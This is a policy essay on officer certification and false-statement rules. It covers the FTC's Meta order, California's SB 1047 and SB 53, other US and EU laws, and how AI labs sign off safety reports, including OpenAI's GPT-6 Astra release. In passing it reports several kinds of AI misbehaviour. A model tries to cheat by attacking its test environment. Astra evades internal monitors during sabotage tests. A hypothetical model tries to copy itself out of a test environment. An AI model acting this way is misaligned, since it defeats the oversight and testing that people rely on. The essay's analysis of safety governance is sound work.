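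The FTC also accused Meta of misrepresenting how much user data app developers could access and of misleading parents about Messenger Kids, its messaging app for children. Coding errors had let children talk in group chats and group video calls with contacts their parents had not approved, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Meta chose both assessors, first PricewaterhouseCoopers and then Protiviti, but the rules were stricter for Protiviti. The FTC had to approve the choice, the board committee had to agree to any removal, and the assessor could not rely primarily on management's assertions. Protiviti then reported gaps that the FTC considered serious. The comparison is weak because it covers only one company and two assessors, but it is consistent with the Gujarat trial, where auditors reported more truthfully once they depended less on the plants they checked.

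The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also wanted Meta to stop releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data* objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The proposal suggests that the FTC had lost confidence in the existing safeguards, including Zuckerberg's certifications, because it would give an outsider the power he already had to hold back a launch.

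Meta's head of communications called the FTC's move a "political stunt" and promised to "vigorously fight" it, according to JD Supra. The American Action Forum's *Biden FTC's Regulation Through Consent Decree* criticised the evidence as largely outdated or incomplete, because the FTC was relying on a 2021 report when a second one was probably due within months. That is a fair objection to drastic new restrictions, but it doesn't refute the finding that the gaps existed in 2021.

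### Was any certificate false?

The FTC does not appear to have publicly accused Zuckerberg or a compliance officer of signing a false certificate. The law firms that summarised the 2023 allegations describe failures in the programme and misleading statements to users. However, much of the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause* is redacted, so outsiders cannot entirely rule out such an accusation.

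One innocent explanation is timing. A judge approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, according to the FTC. Facebook then had 180 days to set up its programme, and the assessor's first report covered the next 180 days, which ended in about April 2021. But officers had to certify only full quarters that began after the order's first anniversary. If the order took effect soon after the judge approved it, the first quarterly certificate covered July to September 2021, after the period the assessor examined.

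The first annual certificate, due at about the same time, is harder to explain away. Its signers had to draw on privacy reports from the preceding year, so it probably overlapped with the assessor's period. The FTC should already have had the assessor's report by then, so Meta could truthfully say it had disclosed the gaps. But disclosure would not make the other statement true, that Meta had implemented the order "in all material respects". It is hard to see how Meta could have done so when the programme's deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public, unless it had fixed them by the time its officers signed.

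Meta may have fixed the gaps, added a caveat to the certificate, or disagreed with the FTC about what was material. The order requires Meta to send its certificates to the FTC but not to publish them, so outsiders can't compare what the officers signed with what the assessor found. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenting commissioner, complained about this lack of public transparency in 2019, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*.

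### Who can change the order?

The dispute has since been mostly about procedure. Meta asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, to stop the FTC. In November 2023 he ruled that he lacked jurisdiction, and Meta appealed (Riley). The FTC (2024) then decided that it had the authority to modify such orders, subject to that appeal. At a hearing in November 2024, Meta's lawyer argued that Facebook had expressly agreed in the 2012 order to later modifications, but had not done so in the order that replaced it (FTC transcript).

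In May 2025 a federal appeals court reversed Kelly's decision. The new privacy order was attached to the settlement he had approved, so his court kept jurisdiction over it (Mealey's *D.C. Circuit*, 2025). When the two sides returned to a judge in Washington in November 2026, Meta's lawyer argued that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement and the FTC has none (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

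More than three years after the FTC proposed its changes, the parties are still arguing about who may decide on them. The 2020 order apparently remains in force, and Zuckerberg still has to certify privacy compliance.

### Did the settlement let executives off?

The settlement released Facebook's officers and directors from any claim that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, whether or not the FTC knew of the violation. Chopra called this a "giveaway". He noted that the majority did not cite any deposition of Zuckerberg or another officer, although the FTC routinely questions and charges the heads of small firms. Slaughter would have sued Zuckerberg along with the company.

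Simons and colleagues replied that a trial would have taken years and won less. The largest penalty a court had imposed in an FTC consumer-protection case was $168 million, against the television company Dish Network. That was 12% of Dish's profits, about half the share that Facebook agreed to pay. Simons and colleagues also doubted that a judge would have reorganised Facebook's board. They said the new order held Zuckerberg accountable because he would have to certify compliance under threat of civil and criminal penalties.

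The dissenters have the better argument about past conduct. The majority may have been right that the release was a worthwhile concession, but a certificate covering 2021 can't be used to hold anyone accountable for conduct in 2014. Chopra made this point in a footnote.

The majority's claim about the future is more plausible, but certification adds less than the claim suggests. According to Chopra, officers of a company under an FTC order already had to take "all reasonable steps" to make it comply, and could be personally liable if they didn't. This is close to the British standard under which TSB's chief information officer paid a fine without having lied. A prosecutor using the false-statement law, however, has to prove a deliberate lie. The certificate might even help a careless executive, who, if accused of asking too few questions, could point to the order's list of what signers should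 rely on.

The certificate does make it harder for Zuckerberg to plead ignorance. Four times a year, he must review a summary of the material privacy risks that his staff have identified. If he certified compliance after a summary described a serious breach, prosecutors would have the kind of document they lacked against Richard Scrushy, but a summary that left the breach out would not help them.

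Nobody has yet tested whether an officer who signs a false certification would be penalized. In 2023 the FTC considered Meta's violations serious enough to propose a veto over its products, but published accounts of the proposal mention no penalty for Zuckerberg or any other signer.

Meta has faced a larger penalty for statements that no officer had to certify. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and other subjects, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The following month a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, for its false statements on privacy (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

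## Signed statements and false-statement rules in AI safety laws

The FTC made Zuckerberg certify his company's compliance only after accusing it of breaking an earlier order. California's SB 1047 would have required a signed statement from every company that trained a large enough AI model, not just those accused of violations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later and forbids false statements about severe risks, but it doesn't require an officer to sign anything.

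### How SB 1047's certificate changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill went through ten rounds of amendments before it passed at the end of August, according to the version history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its final version mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing power.

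The California Legislature's draft of 8 April already required a yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Companies would have sent it to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division.

In that draft, the penalty of perjury applied to a different document. A developer would be exempt from most of the bill's duties if it concluded, before training a model, that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. To claim the exemption, it had to certify the basis for its conclusion under penalty of perjury. The harsher penalty made some sense there, because the state would require little else from a company that claimed the exemption.

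Eight days later, the California Legislature's next draft put the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury too. Both drafts protected a developer that claimed the exemption by mistake but in good faith, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. New York's financial regulator had already refused to give firms a similar safe harbour for admitting weak cybersecurity.

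In its draft of 5 June, the California Legislature made the exemption easier to swear to by requiring "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. It specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

The biggest changes to SB 1047 came in August. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. They also renamed the certification a "statement of compliance" and had it sent to the state's attorney general. The renaming changed little because a named officer still had to sign.

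Abolishing the Division may have left no one required to review the certificates. The April drafts required the Division to review them every year and publish a summary of what it found. Calvin says the amendments moved the Division's three most important jobs to another agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Reviewing the certificates was not one of them. The attorney general would have received the statements, but the sponsors' account does not mention anyone who had to read them.

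### What the officer would have signed

Under section 22603(f) of the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to submit the statement every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. It had to include at least:

- **The harms.** An assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and the outcome of the company's own pre-release assessment. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.
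- **The weaknesses of the safety rules.** An assessment of the risk that the company could follow its safety protocol and still fail to prevent those harms.
- **The officer's own checking.** A description of the process the officer used to verify compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the tests that supported the statement, and contact details for any third parties the officer relied on.

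The second item is unusual because the officer had to explain how the company's controls might fail, whereas finance and security chiefs certify that their controls work. The officer would have found it hard to answer honestly with only an assurance that the controls worked.

The third item is the best part of the design. Readers of most certificates in other fields learn that an officer checked something, but not what the officer checked. New York's security chiefs keep their evidence in the firm's files, and the FTC's order lets Zuckerberg rely on a summary. The April drafts of SB 1047 had no such item and gave the Division only a general power to ask for other useful information.

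Carlos Abarca told TSB's board that he was satisfied with a supplier's confirmation, but the board never saw the supplier's letter. Under SB 1047, he would have had to describe the letter and say whom to call about it. Suppose Dana Reyes, Northfield's chief technology officer, relied on an outside laboratory that still had two tests to run. The attorney general's staff could have phoned the laboratory and learned that the tests were unfinished. But the bill required contact details only for third parties, so Reyes could have left out the name of her own head of testing if she had relied on that person instead.

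The bill also made the statement easier to check. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and keep those records for five years after the model went out of use. The safety protocol had to state its requirements clearly enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the company had followed them. The order against Facebook had no such standard, which was one of Commissioner Chopra's main complaints about it.

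Reyes could not have delayed the model's release by refusing to sign, because the first statement was due up to 30 days afterward. But if she had refused, the company could have replaced her only with a more senior officer, such as the chief executive, and not with a more willing junior. That officer would then have had to answer for the statement.

### The fight over perjury

The start-up funder Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the industry group Chamber of Progress noted that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison. It imagined prosecutors investigating a developer because a criminal used its model to write a phishing email, and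 compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement under oath. An honest mistake is not perjury, and neither is a wrong prediction about a model or a harm the model causes.

Wiener was right about this. If Reyes certified that Northfield 4 was unlikely to help an attacker and it later did, she would have made a bad prediction. To commit perjury, she would have to write something like "our tests found nothing" after reading results that showed the opposite.

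In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, the start-up founder Chris Lengerich objected that developers would have to do the impossible and swear to a model's capabilities before training it. This was a fair criticism of the exemption, because a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But from 16 April no developer had to claim the exemption, and one that was unsure could accept the bill's other duties instead.

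In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng worried about the yearly certificate. He pointed out that leading researchers disagree about what harms models might cause, and asked how a team of developers could settle the question under penalty of perjury. He also feared that a jury might decide years later that safeguards which had seemed reasonable at the time were not.

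An officer who doesn't know whether a model could do something can truthfully say so, which answers Ng's first point. His second point confuses liability for carelessness with liability for perjury. A jury might well decide in hindsight that a company had been careless, but perjury requires a deliberate lie. Ng himself suggested that developers could protect themselves by relying on expert advice, to show that they had not meant to lie.

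The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". The firm predicted that lawyers would therefore tell officers to list every risk they could think of, and readers would learn less. It cited research on financial reports, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts.

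This is the strongest objection, and removing the perjury penalty would only partly have met it. Suppose Reyes submitted an unranked list of 60 possible harms. Every item could be true, and the attorney general would still not know which two or three most worried Northfield's own testers. Even without a criminal penalty, a company has reasons to pad the list, because having already given a warning helps it in any later lawsuit. A drafter could discourage padding by requiring the officer to rank the harms or name the test results that most concerned people inside the company.

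Removing the perjury penalty probably did not weaken the bill much, judging by finance, where criminal convictions for false certification have been rare and prosecutors have struggled to prove what an executive knew. According to Calvin, existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied. However, perjury was the only penalty in the bill aimed at the signer personally, and the remaining civil penalties would have fallen on the company.

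Another August amendment weakened enforcement more by limiting the main civil penalty to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Under the final text, that penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If Northfield had spent $300 million on computing, it would have faced up to $30 million for a first violation and up to $90 million for each later one.

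If Reyes certified that Northfield had run every required test when it had skipped two, and nobody was harmed, the company would have owed nothing under this clause. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an order or used other laws. If someone then used the model to attack a hospital, the same false statement could have helped make Northfield liable for the full $30 million. Basing the penalty on later harm is a sensible way to punish dangerous products, but it gives officers little reason to be accurate about the many risks that never lead to harm.

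### The audit and the veto

SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2026. The April drafts had mentioned outside audits only "as appropriate". Legislators therefore strengthened the audit requirement while weakening the penalty for a false signature. The evidence from Gujarat and from defence contracting suggests this was a good trade.

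The auditor would have examined compliance with all of section 22603, including the duty to submit the officer's statement. The audit report had to assess the company's internal controls and whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The lead auditor had to sign the report, and the company had to publish a redacted version. The public would not have seen the officer's statement, which went only to the attorney general.

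The bill forbade auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything material. An auditor who did so could face a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed, capped at $10 million for related violations. The bill was therefore stricter with dishonest auditors than with dishonest officers. But the developer chose and paid the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. State regulations on auditors' independence might have reduced this conflict of interest.

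Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", but he did not mention the signed statement or the audit, so his message doesn't show whether he thought they would work.

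### False-statement rules without a signature

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener then wrote a new bill, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their catastrophic risk assessments. The law does not require an officer to sign either document.

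Instead, it forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Each penalty would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

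SB 53's exemption for false statements requires both good faith and reasonableness. A ban on *knowingly* false statements is hard to apply when the head of testing knew that a figure was wrong but the executive who approved it did not. To qualify for SB 53's exemption, the company has to show that the statement was reasonable, and it will struggle to do so if nobody asked the head of testing. This gives the company a reason to check the report before publishing it, which is much of what certification is supposed to achieve.

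SB 53's ban on false statements covers whatever the company says about catastrophic risk, including in a blog post or an interview, while an officer's certificate covers only a particular document. The law's weakness is that no individual has to answer for the report. If Northfield publishes something false, Reyes can say that she never vouched for it, and it may take investigators months to work out who did.

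The law does not require an outside audit either. A large developer must disclose how much it involved third-party evaluators, but it can lawfully report that it involved none.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect AI governance elsewhere. New York and Illinois have already followed with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

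New York's RAISE Act, as amended, lets the attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office inside NYDFS, the regulator that already collects signed cybersecurity certificates from banks and insurers. If New York ever required a similar certificate from AI companies, NYDFS would already have years of experience with the problems that arise in such filings.

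The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban knowingly inaccurate statements and require a yearly outside audit of large developers. It would be harder to enforce than SB 53 against a company whose executives had not asked questions, because the government would have to prove that the company knew a statement was inaccurate. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

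Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Act is a bipartisan draft that nobody has formally introduced. If courts interpreted the override to cover SB 53's false-statement rule, California would have to rely on more general laws.

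### The California bills of December 2026

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new session. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsors (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would revise SB 53 and place outside safety evaluators inside the major AI companies. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) reports that it would also cover more companies and extend the rules to more of the model development process.

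Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". AB 1 would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 calculations to 10^25 and count AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and expects its authors to fix some technical problems.

An embedded evaluator working in the company's building could see a bad test result in the same week as Reyes, while a yearly auditor might arrive months after the model's release. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may start to see things as the staff do, and the Gujarat trial suggests that a lot will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators.

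State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more aggressive bill, SB 27, on the same day. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that it would set transparency requirements for frontier developers and limit the computing resources they can use for certain purposes. Mowshowitz explains that these limits apply to AI research and development, and that the bill would also set minimum spending on safety and security. An officer's statement about a computing limit would be easier to check than a claim that a model is safe, because a company's chips and electricity use leave records.

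The politics have changed a lot since 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is co-sponsoring both bills, and Mowshowitz quotes individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support them. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports another proposal that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. This appears to be what critics feared in 2024, when they accused SB 1047 of threatening developers with prison over what their models did, although that bill's perjury clause punished only lies.

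Criminal liability for an escape could make reports less candid. Reyes might hesitate to record that Northfield 4 had tried to copy itself out of a test environment if prosecutors could use her report as evidence of a crime. Legislators could reduce this risk by making prompt disclosure a defence, as the early drafts of SB 1047 did for mistaken exemptions.

### Europe's signed declaration

Article 47 of the European Union's AI Act already requires the provider of each high-risk AI system to draw up a signed declaration of conformity and keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. High-risk systems include many that employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance.

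Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system and the provider, and state that the system conforms to the Act and that the provider alone is responsible for the declaration. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data-protection law. It must cite any technical standards the provider relied on and name any outside body that took part in the assessment. It must also include the date and place, the signature, the signer's name and job, and the company on whose behalf they signed.

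The EU AI Act's declaration of conformity requires much less detail than SB 1047's statement. The signer doesn't have to describe what they read, whom they asked, or how the safeguards might fail. The Act also doesn't say how senior the signer must be, so a provider could have a mid-level compliance manager sign. A separate file of technical documents supports the declaration, and regulators can demand it. Providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems, but some systems, such as certain biometric ones, may need an outside assessment.

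A company that breaches its duties as a provider faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone lied, but they consider intent and negligence when they set the amount. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than any penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

Northfield would need a declaration if it sold a hiring tool built on Northfield 4, but not for releasing the model, because a frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

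| Law or bill | Who answers for the statement | When a false statement breaks the rule | Largest penalty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, draft of 16 April 2024 | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer, and the company | The signer lied wilfully (perjury) | Four years in prison for the signer | Audits "as appropriate" |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | The same officer signed, but the company would have paid | The bill set no specific test for the officer | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if there was harm or imminent danger | Yearly audit |
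| California SB 53 (law) | The company | It is materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and in good faith | $1 million per violation | None required |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (law) | The company | It is false or misleading | $1 million, then $3 million | Oversight by a state office |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The company | The company knew it was inaccurate | $1 million per violation, counted daily | Yearly audit of large developers |
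| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | The company, through a named signer | The system or declaration does not comply | €15 million or 3% of revenue | Required for some systems |

SB 1047 is the only entry that specifies which officer must sign, and the only one that requires the signer to explain how they checked.

### What general law already covers

Even where no AI law applies, the FTC can act against a company for a false statement about AI safety because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone signed the claim.

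In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena is a request for evidence, so it does not show that either company made a false statement.

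Without a certification, the FTC has to demand testimony to find out afterwards which executives knew about an incident and who approved the public account of it. A statement like SB 1047's would give it a starting point: one officer's name and a list of what that officer had read.

Consumer law works much better against some false safety claims than others. If Northfield promised to delete users' conversations after 30 days and didn't, the promise would clearly have mattered to customers. A false claim that Northfield 4 can't help anyone build a biological weapon is more dangerous, but a shop that rents the model to answer questions about deliveries might have rented it even if it had known the truth. The FTC could struggle to show that the claim affected consumers' choices. SB 53 avoids this problem because it covers false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they influenced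 a sale.

The FTC's first remedy is also usually weak. It often can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and instead obtains an order that exposes the company to large fines for the next one. Facebook came under such an order in 2012 and was fined for violating it in 2019. State consumer-protection law can be much harsher. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over statements that no officer had certified, which is 25,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

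## Who signs off safety reports inside AI companies

SB 53 requires large developers to publish transparency reports but lets each developer choose who approves them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has or shares the final say. Google's published rules don't name the person or committee that decides. None of the three companies' rules requires anyone to sign the published report by name, so the reports come without an officer's certification.

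### Who decides

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all its public models and some internal ones, and has to explain whether their benefits justify their risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans for the models can go ahead.

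Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the report, the decision and the internal comments only after the two executives have approved it. The Trust elects some of the board's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. But the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

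A second check is useful here because any company in a race can use that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which presumably include whether marginal risk mattered enough to require the board's approval.

At OpenAI, staff compile a model's test results in a Capabilities Report and its protections in a Safeguards Report. A Safety Advisory Group reads both and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

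OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. OpenAI (2025) says in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee can also delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's board therefore has a clearer written power to overrule the chief executive than Anthropic's board does, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require the board to approve any release.

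In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The part on who is responsible for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe, and refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides. An investigator would learn very little from it about which person had vouched for a report.

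Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer still about who signs off. Once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google can normally release it to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework's single paragraph on governance names no role or committee. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the governance section thin.

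According to a separate report from Google (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The framework mentions neither body, so it is unclear whether its "governance function" is the Launch Review forum.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
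| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What they decide | Whether the Risk Report is adequate, and whether plans can go ahead | Whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
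| Who can overrule them | The board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | The board | Not stated |
| What the board sees | The full report, the decision and internal comments, usually afterwards | Its safety committee can see the process and demand reports | Not stated, though some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council |
| Must anyone sign the published report by name? | No | No | No |

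Most other developers have written down even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

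The study also found that most companies qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. An officer could certify compliance with rules this vague after almost any decision.

These scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a powerful risk officer whom it never mentions would score zero. They also predate the current Anthropic and Google documents. Still, governance was the area where companies' commitments fell furthest short of what they could have committed to. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries already offer governance models to copy, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still immature.

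### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how a company turns a test result into a published safety judgement. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

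On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The statement the company published that month lists only "OpenAI" as its author.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The researchers worried that it had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

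OpenAI also tested the safeguards with a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other filters and monitoring back up the models' own refusals. Researchers then gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

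On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This sentence matters most and is the one an officer would naturally certify, but its subject is "we". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, described Astra's abilities to reporters that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but that does not mean she accepted the risk. Under the framework, the person who did so was the chief executive or a designee, and the announcement does not name anyone.

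According to the same announcement, OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on its own safeguards on 1 September. An officer who certified the safeguards that day would have been vouching for unfinished work, as Carlos Abarca did at TSB. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that it had done new rounds of this testing, and the company released the model. The late tests may well have gone smoothly, but the certificate should come after the last test that it relies on.

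| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What someone could have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level | The head of testing: which tests were finished and which were not |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient | The authors of the two internal reports: that the results are complete and correct |
| 3 September | Released Astra with a safety overview | The chief executive or designee: what they read, and why they accepted the remaining risk |
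| 29 September | Added a new product to Astra's system card | The same person: whether the earlier judgement still holds |

The system card describes a model's tests and safeguards in detail. OpenAI (2026) amended it on 29 September to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A signature on the 3 September version could not have covered the later material on dots, so a law requiring certification would have to specify when a change requires a new signature.

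OpenAI already writes something close to the text that an officer would need to sign. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop being true. This resembles the part of SB 1047's statement in which an officer would have described how the company's safety rules might fail. OpenAI's version lacks only an officer's signature and a duty to show it to someone outside the company.

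In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Because this was only an expectation, the company could release Astra without an update and arguably keep every promise in the document. But an officer who had to certify compliance would have had a reason to check whether OpenAI had updated the framework, and to explain the decision if it had not.

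The safety overview was quite candid even though no one signed it. It disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left this out. Certification would matter more at a company less willing to publish bad news, or when a result never reached the people writing the overview.

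The US government cannot stand in for a signing officer either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials who reviewed Astra before its release had found nothing to change. But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and that the government expressly does not treat it as clearance.

### When a company falls short of its own rules

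In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways it might have broken the first version of its policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. The list is still on Anthropic's website, along with the company's view that these lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026).

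Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, reasonably, that rushed tests are worse. But the change shows a problem for certification, because the people most likely to sign a certificate would help write the rules they were certifying against. A finance chief cannot relax accounting standards after failing to meet one, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust.

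The rules also change often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes only clarified the policy, and others made it stricter. A yearly certificate that the company "complied with its safety framework" would therefore be hard to interpret unless it listed which version applied when.

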